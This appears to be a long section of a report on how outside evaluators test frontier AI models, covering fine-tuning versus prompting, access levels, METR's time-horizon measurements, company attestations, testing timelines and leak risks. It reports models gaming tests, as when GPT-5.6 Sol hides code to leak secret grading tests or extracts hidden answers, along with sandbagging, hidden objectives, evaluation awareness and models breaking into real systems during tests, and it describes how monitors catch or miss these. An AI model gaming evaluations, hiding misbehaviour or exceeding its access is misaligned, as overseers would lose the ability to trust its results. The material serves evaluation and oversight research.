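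Users of a closed model can't tamper with it, so the more relevant question is whether tampering helps predict what prompts that nobody has thought of yet could do. Che and colleagues used five prompting techniques as stand-ins for these future prompts. The better of two fine-tuning techniques did at least as well as the best prompting technique on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then contributed a private prompting technique that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

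If the set *E* from the first section contains only set-ups that use prompts, any score from prompts is a lower bound on the best result in *E*. A score from fine-tuning lies outside *E* and is usually higher than that best result, so it can serve as a rough upper estimate of what users might get by prompting. The estimate might be too low if the evaluator's fine-tuning is poor or somebody later finds a very good prompt. This happened for five models out of 65, which gives some indication of how often to expect it, at least for one technique on one small model.

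Tampering results also helped the researchers predict each model's worst result under prompting. When they based the prediction on four other test results, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 if all four came from prompting and 0.83 if they could include tampering. This useful but modest gain raised the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%. The best combinations generally mixed techniques from different families.

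The study's 65 models are far from being independent cases, because all of them descended from the same 8-billion-parameter model and most were snapshots from eight training methods. When Che and colleagues repeated the exercise on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompting, but they found no reliable correlation between the two. The models in the main experiment had also learned the material before the unlearning. Tampering would recover nothing from a model that had never learned it, and the study can't show how a tester would recognise such a model.

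### An audit in which teams had different access

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared investigators with different access more directly. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue an objective it did not disclose. The model had learned about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and it tended to do whatever it believed those systems would rate highly. Four teams who did not know this then looked for anything worrying in the model and for its cause.

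Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no training data, failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke the behaviour with prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features that are easier for people to interpret.

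This result is often cited as evidence for white-box access, and it is some evidence. But the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the design can't separate the value of one from the value of the other. The winners had what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access as well as white-box access. Only one team had restricted access, so skill or luck might also explain part of the difference. The teams were looking for an objective, which is a cause of behaviour, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation looks for an ability. The result applies best to sandbagging, where the evaluator is also looking for something the model does not show by default.

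### Open-weight models in the hands of government testers

Open-weight models are the only ones for which outsiders regularly have everything except the training data and the developer's records. In September 2025 CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek weights, ran them on servers it controlled, and used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. In 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model.

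Having the weights let CAISI avoid several problems with testing through an API. DeepSeek had no say in whether CAISI tested the model or what CAISI published. It never saw the private test questions, since the queries did not pass through its servers. The model could not change during the test, and anyone who doubts CAISI's figures can download the same file and check its digital fingerprint. Because any skilled user can tamper with open weights, the tampered model's score is also direct evidence of what such users could get from the model. Developers have not always tested for this. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering before it released the weights.

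Evaluators can fine-tune an open model on any examples they choose, but for a closed model they still depend on whatever variant the developer provides. A closed model may therefore score lower because its capabilities were elicited less thoroughly. This difference in access cannot explain why a closed model scores higher, as the American models mostly did in 2025.

The evaluator also has to supply the hardware. The memory needed to store a model's weights is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used for each one. DeepSeek's 2025 models had 671 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, so their weights take up about 671 gigabytes. A leading accelerator chip that year held 141 gigabytes, so the weights would fill at least five chips. In practice the evaluator needs a server with eight, because the model also needs working memory. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip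 per hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $4,000 for a week running continuously. A national institute can easily afford that, but it would be a noticeable expense for many university groups, and a large set of long agent tasks may need several such servers.

Training needs much more memory. A common method of updating every weight takes about 12 bytes per parameter, because it stores a gradient and two running averages alongside each weight. A model with 671 billion parameters would need about 8 terabytes, or 58 of the same chips. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights takes far less memory and often works nearly as well. Che and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, for which even full training needs only about 96 gigabytes and fits on one chip. Much of the published evidence on tampering comes from models of roughly this size, and evaluators are applying it to models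 perhaps a hundred times larger.

Evaluators who download the weights also take on the engineering needed to run the model. If their serving software formats prompts differently from the way the model saw them in training, or compresses the weights too far, scores will fall for reasons unrelated to the model, and the result will look like an ordinary low score. Evaluators can catch most such errors by comparing their scores on a few harmless benchmarks with the developer's published figures.

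### When looking inside misleads

An evaluator with deeper access can still run every simpler test, so one who uses that access well should do at least as well overall. But individual white-box tools can do worse than prompts. In Che and colleagues' study, the best prompting technique reached 75% on the biology test with the original Llama model, before any unlearning, while the best tampering technique reached 71%. An evaluator who had skipped prompting because fine-tuning was available would have reported the lower figure. This is a real risk when time is limited, because white-box methods take longer to set up.

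Tools that read activations have a further problem, which is that nobody knows how often they are wrong on a new model. Take the 6.5% of cases in which Anthropic's tools found unspoken evaluation awareness. Suppose, with invented error rates, that the tools catch 90% of true cases and wrongly flag 5% of the others. The true share *ρ* then satisfies

0.065 = 0.90*ρ* + 0.05(1 − *ρ*)

which gives about 1.8%. If the tools wrongly flag only 1%, the same 6.5% implies a true share of about 6.2%. The reading is identical and the conclusion differs by a factor of more than three. To settle on one, the evaluator needs cases where the truth is known, and for a model's unspoken suspicions there may be none. Apollo Research quotes the 6.5% without error rates. It also cites later work by Anthropic in which a different tool, which translates activations into sentences, picked up signs of evaluation awareness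 16% of the time. Neither figure can check the other unless both tools examined the same model on the same tests.

The same uncertainty led the blue team in the sandbagging game to set aside its probes' correct warning about Cedar.

Interpretation is the other difficulty. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, which builds tools for reading models' internals, argued that neural networks are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, with each neuron's positive and negative activations counted separately. Some people at OpenAI called the work a historic advance. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* reports that specialists were less enthusiastic, and warns that the figure is not directly comparable with an earlier estimate of 1.7%. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty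 of Something Grown* is hopeful about the work but describes the field as very far from a solution, and quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic on the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Even if Cammarata is right, his result would be of limited use for testing capabilities. A neuron that responds to a particular class of toxin shows that the model represents the concept, but not that it can plan a synthesis, notice a failed step and correct it. To find that out, the evaluator still has to set the task and see whether the model completes it. Internal evidence is more useful for deciding what to test. If the activations suggest knowledge that the model's answers do not show, the evaluator can focus fine-tuning on that area. Finding no such knowledge in the activations is only weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, because the tool may have missed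 it.

### Outsiders inside closed models

Almost all of this evidence comes from open-weight models or from developers studying their own models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. In May, Apollo Research was still arguing that evaluators should get access to activations, and said the secure infrastructure for this had not yet been built.

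This changed in November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will mainly study alignment, monitoring and OpenAI's own tests. The general list of resources OpenAI offers them, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes model checkpoints, source code and training data but does not mention activations or gradients. Goodfire's researchers will instead work at OpenAI and analyse model internals during training. Their access includes internal signals from the training process, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese technology news report.

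This is effectively white-box work by outsiders on a closed model, though it is unclear how much Goodfire will be able to see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four because nobody has defined the "deep access" it will receive. The purpose also differs from checking a claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, and remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had earlier explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Anthropic invested $1 million in the company in 2025. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

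The statement by Charnock and colleagues is therefore out of date if it means that no developer of a closed model has agreed to let outsiders study its internals. It still appears to hold for dangerous capability evaluations. No announcement gives any of the four organisations the task of using activations or gradients to re-test a published claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and public examples of such tests are still found only on open-weight models.

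## Test materials, transcripts and time

An external evaluator can test the right model variant and still get a different result from the developer's, because scores also depend on the test questions, scoring rules, scaffold and settings. Model reports seldom disclose all of these. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the STREAM reporting standard, concede that even a highly detailed report may not let anyone replicate every result, because the developer may have used private versions of the model, scaffold or test.

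Much of the evidence on how far a missing item can move a result comes from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks by themselves. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR counts length in the hours a skilled person would need. It has the model attempt a suite of mostly software tasks and fits a curve to the results:

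*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the task length, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

### What a rerun needs

Anyone reproducing a result needs the same tasks. When METR (2026) updated its suite in January, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though none of the models had changed. A few faulty tasks can also shift an estimate. In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguously worded. Leaving them out raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had looked for faults only in failed runs, so the correction was likely to raise the estimate.

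A test's answer format and grading rules can hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and its o3 and o1 models both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress between the two models. OpenAI had not departed from an existing standard, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report.

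METR also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for coding agents, and measured a time horizon below an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold. The comparison is rough because the two runs used somewhat different tasks. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working. A reproducer who assumed that the developer's scaffold was the best would have reported a much shorter time horizon than METR did.

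A customer cannot always reproduce the developer's settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company ran its dangerous capability evaluations at the model's maximum verbosity, which was higher than any setting its API offered, and that verbosity can change scores. Interfaces can also complicate testing. The interface METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not return several alternative answers to a single request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per step. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt to compensate.

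Reports also need to state the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. If a model solves a task in 30% of independent attempts, the average over four attempts is 30%. If the evaluator counts the task as solved when any of the four succeeds, the figure is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

A model's name may not identify the exact checkpoint. OpenAI gave METR a checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November 2025 and confirmed on 11 November that it was the final one. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and advised METR to run its tests again. An evaluator who had finished testing by then could have published scores distorted by the bug.

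### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator who has the model, the tasks and the scaffold can still be unable to settle on a score. In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up Codex. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use for grading. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

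METR normally marks such runs as failures. It also calculated what would happen under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far above the range where it trusts its tasks.

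The estimates differ so much because the suite has few long tasks, and those tasks determine the far end of the curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. A curve like METR's through those two points crosses 50% at about 11 hours. If cheating runs raise the second figure to 65%, the curve no longer crosses 50% within the suite. Extending it puts the crossing at about 150 hours, which makes the time horizon about 13 times as long.

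When a model cheats on a task, as when it refuses one in a test through the public API, nobody learns whether it could have solved the task honestly. The first and last rows of the table give lower and upper bounds for that set-up. The middle row is doubtful if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck. The right rule for counting cheating runs also depends on the threat being tested. For example, a model that breaks into its own grading system has given some evidence about its hacking ability but little about its software engineering.

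A reproducer who received only the final scores would have had no way to choose between these figures and no reason to think there was a choice. The grader records a pass when the submitted work passes its tests, and work that copies a hidden answer can pass. The evidence of cheating is in the commands the model ran. Rerunning the test would not help either, because a second evaluator with the same model and flawed tasks would probably see similar cheating, get a similar score, and report that the result had replicated.

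METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own figures.

### Transcripts and reasoning traces as evidence

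A transcript records every message, command and tool output in a run, and a reasoning trace records the model's chain of thought. If a model reads a hidden file, the transcript shows that it did, and the trace may show whether it knew that it wasn't supposed to.

METR checks transcripts with an AI monitor and then by hand. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the monitor checked 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating. Human reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Almost half of the flags were wrong, so people had to check them. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models, which suggests that it missed few cases here, unless GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated in ways those models had not.

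METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published in August 2025, relied more on reasoning traces. METR used them to look for sandbagging, with a monitor reviewing 789 runs, and found no clear evidence of it. People reading the traces found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and adjusted its approach to the kind of test. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on, though in others it misidentified the test or the organisation behind it.

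Traces are better evidence on hard tasks than on easy ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a separate experiment in which models could answer some questions only by using planted clues. When using a clue required reasoning, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. A model that can underperform without reasoning might leave no sign of it in its trace. The monitor METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so a clean result does not rule out sandbagging. METR had visible reasoning for only 81 of its runs on that model, and it draws no confident conclusions from them.

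### What a company attestation can support

Some facts that affect a result don't appear in any transcript. An evaluator cannot tell from its own runs whether the developer knows a much better way to prompt the model, or whether training discouraged the model from writing down certain thoughts. For GPT-5, METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about such facts. A developer's written answer to such a question is a company attestation.

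OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR reported that this information made it much more confident in its conclusions than it had been in earlier pre-release tests.

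METR's measured time horizon for GPT-5, about 2 hours 15 minutes, is a lower bound on what the model could do. If OpenAI's statement about elicitation is true, nobody at OpenAI knew how to get drastically more out of the model, which the test itself cannot show. This makes a claim that the model lacks a capability more credible. It doesn't show that no better method exists, since a developer that has not looked hard for one can honestly give the same answer. The word "drastically" also leaves room for a technique that would raise the score by, say, a third.

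According to the summary of OpenAI's assurances for GPT-5, OpenAI knew of no such techniques. Three months later, according to the summary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had shared any such techniques with METR. The earlier wording implies that METR's set-up was close to the best OpenAI knew of. The later wording implies only that METR had heard of any better methods, and two weeks may not have been long enough to use them.

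METR wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had assumed they were true for its assessment. The public cannot read OpenAI's exact answers and has to rely on METR's summary. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a forum comment that METR had redacted the specific language of the GPT-5 checklist and some longer extracts from the reasoning traces, and that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. Both later evaluations also took place under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, although METR reports that its conclusions did not change as a result of OpenAI's review. METR cautions the public against treating the Sol evaluation as formal oversight.

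Evaluators can make attestations more useful by showing which conclusions depend on them. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it received a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence shaped a conclusion. Mowshowitz reports that the terms Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November 2026 go further. Apollo may publish a finding based on conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

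Brundage and colleagues build this difference into their scale for audits. At the lower assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now. As a partial remedy, Apollo Research has proposed that an independent body read the sensitive training records and publish only its conclusion. Readers would then have to trust that body instead of the developer.

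### Hazardous test content

Biology tests are especially hard to share. A question that measures whether a model can help make a weapon may describe a step in making one, and the answer key may explain how to get that step right. Even a list of topics could show a malicious reader which steps matter. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because they may end up in the training data of later models.

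STREAM, a reporting template, lets a developer describe how it ran such a test without publishing the test's contents. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, covering the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with people, and the interpretation. For example, a developer can report the number of questions, the answer format, how often human graders agreed with each other, the number of runs and the scores of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues also want one example question with a sample answer. They recommend that developers leave out sensitive details where necessary, give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body in the model report.

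Reed and colleagues compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. All three reports appeared in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. None included an example question or full details of elicitation, and none stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and the steps of making them. That description doesn't make clear whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which matter very differently to a would-be attacker. One harmless or redacted example would have helped readers tell which it was.

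Missing comparisons can also make test results hard to interpret. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, and the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. However, the human scores for one test came from a harder version of it.

A completed template lets readers judge a test's design, but they cannot repeat the test. In biology, independent checking depends on a few organizations that can hold the questions securely or, like SecureBio, write their own.

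### How long evaluators have had

Developers and evaluators do not always disclose how long a test lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the durations they have made public, mostly with quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so it is useful for finding sources but is not authoritative. It may also be unrepresentative, because it leaves out tests of undisclosed length. OpenAI's system card and METR's own report give the same durations as the two METR rows in the table below.

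| Model | Release | External evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of adversarial testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
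| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, for two checkpoints |

These periods are much shorter than the 20 business days that a European code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. The table does not show an increase in the time before release between 2025 and spring 2026.

A week is enough to run automated tests that the evaluator has already built, if the model is stable and the rate limits are generous. It may also be enough to support a claim that the model has a capability. Charnock and colleagues write that longer periods give evaluators time to design tests for the particular model, rerun them, and adapt and debug them. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before release. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant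 amount of time, so it dropped out of the evaluation and gave no formal assessment.

If a person needed ten minutes to read each of the 789 runs that METR reviewed for GPT-5, reading them all would take about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. A monitor shortens this, but somebody has to check it against known cases and read what it flags.

Fine-tuning takes even longer. The investigators in the sandbagging game had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model, and still ran out of time. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, in which two people could work a total of 48 hours.

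A faulty checkpoint can use up most of the testing period. METR learned of the possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days after receiving the affected version. If it had been given only one week from that point of receipt, it would have had two days left to start again. Studies that measure how much a model helps human volunteers can't be done in a week unless the volunteers have already been recruited, and laboratory work with living cultures can take longer than a week by itself.

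### What the final checkpoint misses

Most of these evaluators tested a model that was nearly ready for release. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model, or earlier versions of it, for months. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because the risks it was studying apply to internal use and theft of the weights. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold halfway through training needs stronger security from that point.

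Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as its example. The attack arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually receive a model, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model, such as whether the developer monitors every internal use, as on the model itself. Apollo stands to gain from this conclusion too, but METR makes a similar argument from its own results.

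METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer such problems, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. The final checkpoint would look much the same whether training had removed the behaviour or only taught the model to hide it. To tell which had happened, an evaluator would need earlier checkpoints, records of what the training rewarded, and reports of incidents inside the company. METR concludes that no traditional pre-release evaluation can settle the question.

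One partial answer is to leave a margin for further development. In November 2025 METR projected how far OpenAI's models might advance over the next six months if past trends held, and estimated a cautious upper limit of 20 hours for their time horizon. It judged that even a model at that limit would be unlikely to cause the kinds of catastrophe it was considering. When METR tested Sol seven months later on an updated suite, the standard estimate of 11.3 hours was within the limit but the other two were far above it, so whether the margin was large enough depends on which estimate is used.

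AISI has suggested that evaluators test again when a model in training overtakes the previous best model, when the developer adds tools or a fine-tuning service after release, and when outside research makes new capabilities easier to bring out. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds.

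Evaluators have begun to get longer periods inside companies. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a METR team, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI puts six people inside the company for four months. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes to study a developer's internal incidents, whether its internal agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much AI is speeding up its research. This work mostly concerns how models behave and how well developers control them, so dangerous capability claims about chemical, biological or cyber threats would still need separate tests. Early access has a drawback for those tests, because an unfinished model keeps changing and a score from one checkpoint may not apply to the next.

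## What can leak, and how structured access limits it

An external evaluator who works inside a developer for months, or who can read a model's activations, could leak far more than one who only sends queries. Developers often give this as a reason for limiting outside access. Past leaks support some of their worries better than others.

### The record of leaks

Developers fear that somebody will copy the weights, the set of files that holds the result of an enormous investment. They also fear that a competitor will learn enough about their methods to build a similar model, or that somebody will misuse a version that lacks safeguards or tamper with the model. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, accepts that outside access can endanger both trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse.

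In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of LLaMA, a language model it was still developing, and its full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta could not take them back. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) blame the leak on a mixture of human error, technical error and inadequate protection. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank.

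Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used token probabilities and a related setting in the public API to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder.

Insiders and customers account for other known or suspected losses. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2025 with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. The same year, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained its models on answers from OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Distillation requires only a customer's account.

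The closest case to a leak through an evaluator came in April 2026, when outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private chat group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they guessed the model's online location using information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that works for AI developers. They reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid notice. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The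 press reports describe people using the model, not copying it, and do not identify the contractor as an external evaluator.

No public account appears to attribute a leak from a closed model to an external evaluator. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies disclose few incidents and few evaluators have held anything as valuable as the weights. Hurel and colleagues note that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Even if none of those assessments led to a leak, the true rate could still be as high as about one leak per ten assessments, by the rule of three.

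Evaluators' security failures have also affected organisations outside the tests, without any model leaking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by the same evaluation partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to it. The models were also running without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents known by then to both a failure of operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company has since developed practices for its external evaluators.

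This record gives developers a strong reason not to hand out copies of the weights, since each copy adds another place from which they can leak. If *k* organisations hold a copy and each has an independent chance *q* of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If *q* is 2%, an invented figure, the chance is 2% for one holder and about 18% for ten. Some holders will also be less secure than others. Hurel and colleagues draw on a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, which grades the protection of weights on five security levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. If a developer protects its weights against a state and an evaluator protects a copy only against amateurs, a state can steal the evaluator's copy.

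The record is a weaker reason for developers to refuse other kinds of access. Developers accept the risk from customers, staff and contractors because their business depends on these groups, and no known case suggests that evaluators are more careless.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to identify the risks each kind of access creates in their Access–Risk Matrix, published in May 2026. They developed it through three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and individual consultations. The 39 experts who took part came from AI developers, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity, policy and government. Google supported the project, although the authors state that the views are their own. The matrix covers only closed models and excludes access for government regulators.

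The matrix has seven categories of risk. Model theft means acquiring a working copy of a model, by taking its weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built a model to build a similar one. Model manipulation means altering the model, for example by planting a hidden behaviour. Safety bypass means getting past the safeguards, and accidental exposure means releasing sensitive material by mistake. The last two are credential compromise, where an intruder obtains an evaluator's login, and access persistence, where access outlasts the agreed period. Another column covers weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, which the paper treats as an outcome of the other risks.

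A high rating means the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps substantially, and a low rating means it helps only a little or indirectly. A dash means the paper gives no rating.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence | Weaponisation |
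|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | – |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – | Medium |
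| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – | Low |
| Scaffold and connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, carries the highest risk, and that queries and evaluation results carry the lowest overall. The table clearly supports the first conclusion, since changing internals has four high ratings and no other row has more than two. The order at the bottom is less clear, because configuration has no high ratings, while queries have a high rating for safety bypass.

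The ratings describe how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. The paper calls them indicative and open to revision, and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of its examples, including the Google and DeepSeek cases, are unrelated to external evaluation.

In the matrix, the access with the highest risk rating is also the access that best reveals a model's hidden abilities. But the risk of giving access to internals depends on how the developer provides it. The matrix puts reading weights and reading activations in one row, and rates the theft risk high because someone could take the weights. An evaluator who reads activations on the developer's server never holds the weights, so the risk should be lower.

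Hurel and colleagues rate the risk from manipulating a model's internals as high, partly because an altered model would affect everyone who used it afterwards. An evaluator can avoid changing the customers' model by fine-tuning a separate copy on the developer's servers. The developer never releases this copy and deletes it after the test. Somebody could still steal or misuse the copy, which may have fewer safeguards than the original. The paper lists no controls for model manipulation, but it recommends fine-tuning in an isolated environment as a control on safety bypass.

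### Using a model without holding a copy

The core of structured access is that the developer runs the model on its own servers and outsiders work with it through an interface. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term and starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

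Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purposes and with which features. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version. In an early example, OpenAI let approved users reach GPT-3 only through its own interface, where the company could monitor them and cut off anyone who broke its rules.

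Shevlane argues that developers cannot match structured access by publishing a model with something left out. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Under structured access, a developer can close a user's account. Developers cannot recall information they have already shared, and recipients can pass it on, as happened with LLaMA a year after Shevlane's chapter.

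He also considers models that run on the user's own computer, with protections such as encrypted weights or weights designed to stop working if anyone changes them. He thinks these protections are harder to enforce because the user controls the machine.

#### What researchers asked for

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what an interface would have to offer to be useful for research. In 32 of the papers, the researchers studied models that they or their organisation had built, and in 22 they studied open models. Only six relied on an API alone, and none of those was about interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

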